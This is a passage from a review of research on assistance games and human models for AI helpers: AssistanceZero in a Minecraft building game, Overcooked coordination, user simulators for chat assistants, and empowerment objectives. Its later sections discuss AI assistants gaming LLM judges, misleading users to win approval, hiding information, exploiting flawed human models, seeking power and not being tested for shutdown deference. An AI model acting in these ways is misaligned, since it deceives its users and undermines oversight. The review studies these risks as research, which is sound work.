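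In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but all three have the same crust. The best plan is to make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask which she wants, and then add the filling. A system that finishes learning the goal before it starts work cannot form this plan. The robot also has no reason to ask questions whose answers would never affect its actions.

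An exact solution to an assistance game is hard to compute because it has to track the probability of every possible goal. Shah said that the 2020 paper analyzed ideal agents and did not try to show how to build one.

### Partners trained with copies of themselves

Programs that practice against copies of themselves have beaten the best human players at Go. In a competitive game, an opponent's mistake only helps the program, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistake hurts both players. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) studied the cooperative case in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, where two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it for a shared reward. The program knows the goal, so it only has to coordinate.

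Programs trained with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but much worse with a network that imitated people. In one kitchen, such a program used only the top pot and waited for the human to deliver soup from it while she was filling the bottom one.

Carroll and colleagues trained another program with an imitation network as its partner. The network learned from about 16 recorded games per kitchen. In a study with 60 people, this program scored significantly higher overall than the self-trained ones. It beat them in three of the five kitchens and roughly matched the best of them in the other two. The imitation network was crude, but it modeled people much better than a copy of the program did.

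### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues added the hidden goal. In their game, set in a version of Minecraft, a person and an assistant build a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Only the person sees the blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier assistance games.

Placing or breaking a block correctly earns both players 1 point, and doing so incorrectly loses them 1 point. (The printed formula subtracts in the wrong order, which would reward mistakes, but the text gives the intended signs.) Placing a block therefore gains points on average only if the assistant is more than 50% sure that it belongs there. At the start of training the assistant is almost always wrong, so when trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, it learned to build almost nothing.

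To make the PPO-trained assistant more active, Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own actions and added a training signal for placing correct blocks. It then built 7% of the house. The first change gives up the shared payoff, and they warn that it could be dangerous, because an assistant with its own reward may gain by keeping the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

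Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible future moves. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and the score. An assistant knows neither what the person will do nor which blocks are correct, so its neural network has to predict both. From the history of the game, the network estimates which actions look promising, how much reward to expect, which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. The search then repeats four steps:

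1. Pick an action for the assistant, favoring those that the network recommends, that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried.
2. Draw an action for the person from the predicted probabilities.
3. Work out the resulting state, and estimate the reward by averaging over the predicted goals.
4. On reaching a new situation, let the network estimate its value and use this to update the value of the actions that led there.

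Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices, the rewards the pair really earned, the true blueprint and the human model's real actions.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the assistant on 1,000 games with houses it had not seen in training, using an imitation network to play the human. Alone, the imitation network took 200 building actions and completed 71% of the house. With the assistant, it took 158 actions and the pair completed 80%, of which the assistant built 27 percentage points. Switching off the assistant's search after training made no difference, so the search helped by improving the assistant's network during training. An assistant without a memory of earlier moves contributed nothing, presumably because it could not combine evidence about the goal.

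### Choosing a human to practice with

The imitation networks learned from 18 recorded games by five people. Each person built alone in half of the games and with an experienced player in the other half. The experimenters had assigned the houses, so the goals were known and the networks did not have to separate people's goals from their mistakes.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. The table shows four of them. Lower prediction error is better.

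| Human model | Prediction error, person alone | Prediction error, person with assistant | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% |
| Reward-maximizing, with search (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% |

Assuming the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the imitation network typically assigned a probability of about 15% to a person's next action, compared with about 0.0005% for the noisily rational model. The noisily rational model built far too fast and in an order that people do not follow.

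Pure imitation predicted people best but built too slowly. A small error can lead the network into a situation missing from its recordings, where it makes further errors. piKL combines the imitation network, which predicts likely actions, with a search that favors those that advance the house. Laidlaw and colleagues weighted the two so that the model built at about the speed of real people. Giving imitation more weight improved the predictions, but the model then completed only 65% of the house in 10 minutes.

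They also trained one assistant with each of the eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the two reward-based models did worst, and those trained with models that combined imitation and search generally did best. As in the experiments on teaching and bias, the model that predicted people best was not the most useful for training an assistant.

### Sixteen people and four kinds of help

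The final assistant, trained with the combined model, reduced that model's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with two assistants trained by imitation alone. One predicted what a builder would do next, and the other also learned from recordings of the experienced helper. Each saved only four or five actions.

Sixteen people then built a house five times each. After a practice round, they built it once alone, once with the imitation assistant that had learned from the helper, once with AssistanceZero and once with an expert human helper, in varying order. They did not know what kind of assistant they had.

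People needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The study is small, but it shows that an assistant trained with a model based on only five people can help other people.

### What a correction tells the assistant

Participants were especially impressed by AssistanceZero's response to corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it broke the rest of them. Nobody had programmed this rule. The human model's actions depend on the blueprint, so breaking a block is evidence about what the blueprint contains.

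Here is an example with invented numbers. The assistant has built a wall four blocks high. It is 70% sure that this height is right and 30% sure that the wall should be three blocks high. The woman then breaks one of the top blocks. If, under the human model, the probability that she does this is 20% when the wall is too high and 1% when it is right, the assistant's probability that the wall is too high rises from 30% to 90%. Breaking each of the other top blocks is now worth 0.8 points on average.

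If the recorded builders had carelessly broken correct blocks 10% of the time, the probability would rise only to 46%, and the assistant would gain slightly by putting the block back. If she broke it again, the probability would reach 63% and the assistant would leave it broken. How much a correction changes the probability therefore depends on the mistakes in the training recordings, so a careful person has to repeat her corrections when the assistant has learned from careless builders.

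### A person who adapts and a model that does not

The human model reacts to what the assistant has just done, but it does not adapt its strategy to how a particular assistant interprets its actions. Real people do adapt to their partners, and in *Overcooked* they learned to keep out of the way of one that stuck to one route. Carroll and colleagues point out that their program could not learn to take advantage of this because the imitation network it trained with never adapted.

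A person who changes her behavior only in ways that improve the result will do at least as well as the assistant's plan assumed, for the same reason that teaching a literal robot does no harm in Milli and Dragan's ranking. But people can also adapt badly, for instance by leaving a wall to the assistant while the assistant is waiting for them. Some of the methods described earlier avoid a fixed human model. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let both players keep learning, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac keep the assumption that the human chooses her actions strategically.

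A robot can also exploit errors in a fixed model of a person. Carroll and colleagues warn that training a robot by reward will lead it to situations in which an imitation network behaves unlike a person. A plan can then look good only because the network wrongly predicts that the person will cooperate. When the researchers gave a planning program a slightly wrong model of its partner, the program got stuck in loops.

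One suggestion is to record people using the newest version of the program and retrain the human model on those recordings. This corrects old errors, but each new version may lead people into situations the recordings don't cover.

### Shutdown and deception in the building game

The building game has no off switch. A player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. The person can undo the assistant's work but cannot stop the assistant, and the assistant never has to choose between waiting for her approval and bypassing her.

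Adding a switch would not be enough to test deference. The robot would need to predict how reliably the human uses it, but nobody presses a switch in the recordings. The network would have to extrapolate to the situation where a wrong prediction matters most.

The tests with all eight human models included assistants that had practiced with very inaccurate ones, but every simulated human was trying to build the house on the blueprint, and all the houses came from the same collection. The tests show that a wrong model makes an assistant less useful, but not what happens if people give systematically misleading corrections or want something that the assistant cannot represent. Carey's faulty robots became dangerous because they could not represent what the human wanted.

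Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove incentives for deception that exist when a system learns from human feedback. This follows from the definition of a shared payoff, but their experiments did not test it. The experiments measured completed blocks, human actions and ratings in a game where both players could see the building. They did not include an assistant trained on human feedback, because the usual training method does not fit the game easily. The argument also does not cover people who see less than the robot. A robot can have reason to hide things from them even when it shares their payoff.

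### From building houses to conversation

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training chat assistants in the same way. They would prompt a language model, possibly with further training on real conversations, to play a user with a hidden task. Another language model would judge whether the assistant had completed the task.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. In a study with 283 people, an assistant trained with a model role-playing a user won 51% of comparisons against the untrained version, no better than chance. An assistant trained with a user model that had learned from real users' messages won 58%. The role-playing users were too predictable and cooperative, and in a separate benchmark, using a larger role-playing model did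 not produce a better assistant.

The judges in this experiment saw the user's hidden intent, as Laidlaw and colleagues recommend. But a judge's score is still an estimate of what the user wants, so an assistant that gains nothing by fooling the user may still gain by fooling the judge. Suh and colleagues used different judges for their benchmark than for training because an assistant can learn to exploit the biases of the judges that trained it.

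*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also tests a version in which the simulated user, rather than a separate judge, produces the reward. Assistants trained this way improved on a benchmark of user requests. But their reward is again a user's approval, so the incentive to mislead the user could return.

### Helping without inferring a goal

Another approach tries to increase the person's control over what happens instead of estimating her reward. Researchers call this control empowerment, and measure it by how much information a person's actions carry about future states. If she gets the same dinner whatever she does, her empowerment is zero. *AvE* (2020) rewards an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment, without assuming that she is rational. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) counts only the influence she has through her current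 behavior, so options she would never use add nothing.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to programs that suggest code. The assistant writes the predictable part and stops where the programmer has a real choice. The training examples come from existing programs. From a given point in a program, a language model estimates the probability of each successive piece of text, and the example ends before the combined probability falls below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1/16 (about 6%) and the next four words have probabilities of 90%, 80%, 70% and 10%. The first three have a combined probability of about 50%, and the fourth would lower it to about 5%, so the assistant learns to suggest three words.

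Eighteen programmers compared this assistant with an ordinary model limited to short suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they would rather use the empowering one. They accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted. Because it made about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, people accepted fewer in total (roughly 17 instead of 21). They seem to have valued being interrupted less. Ellis and colleagues did not compare it with an assistant that infers goals.

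The method still needs a model of the person, since it has to predict what she would write. Unpredictability is also only an upper limit on how much a choice matters. For example, a cook's choice between two identical spoons is unpredictable but has no effect on dinner.

The two approaches can lead to the same behavior. A robot designed to keep Alice's options open would also make the crust and leave the filling to her. But if she has put cherries on the counter, a robot in an assistance game can infer that she wants cherry pie and start on the filling, while a robot that only protects her options has less reason to. The second robot is less useful if she does want cherry pie, but it does less damage if she doesn't.

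An assistant that gives one person more control can reduce another person's control. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) found that an assistant helping one user reduced a bystander's control in 27% to 96% of the simulated environments, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. Ellis and colleagues also mention the risk that someone could train an assistant to increase its own empowerment, which would make it seek power in general.

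### The verdicts

When the robot plans against a fixed human policy, joint optimality is preserved only if the person behaves as the model predicts and the robot solves the planning problem exactly. AssistanceZero solves it only approximately. The first requirement is more realistic for a model trained by imitation than for one defined by a formula, but Carroll and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues both measured losses when the model was wrong.

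AssistanceZero assumes that the assistant and the person share the same payoff. An empowering assistant instead tries to give the person more choices, as a stand-in for what she wants. This weakens the shared-payoff property, because she may prefer a finished dinner to more choices.

These experiments did not test deference or open information. In the building game, the assistant had no way to bypass an off switch or hide the building. The programmers in Ellis and colleagues' study could reject every suggestion, but only because the editor gave the assistant no way to insert code without their consent.
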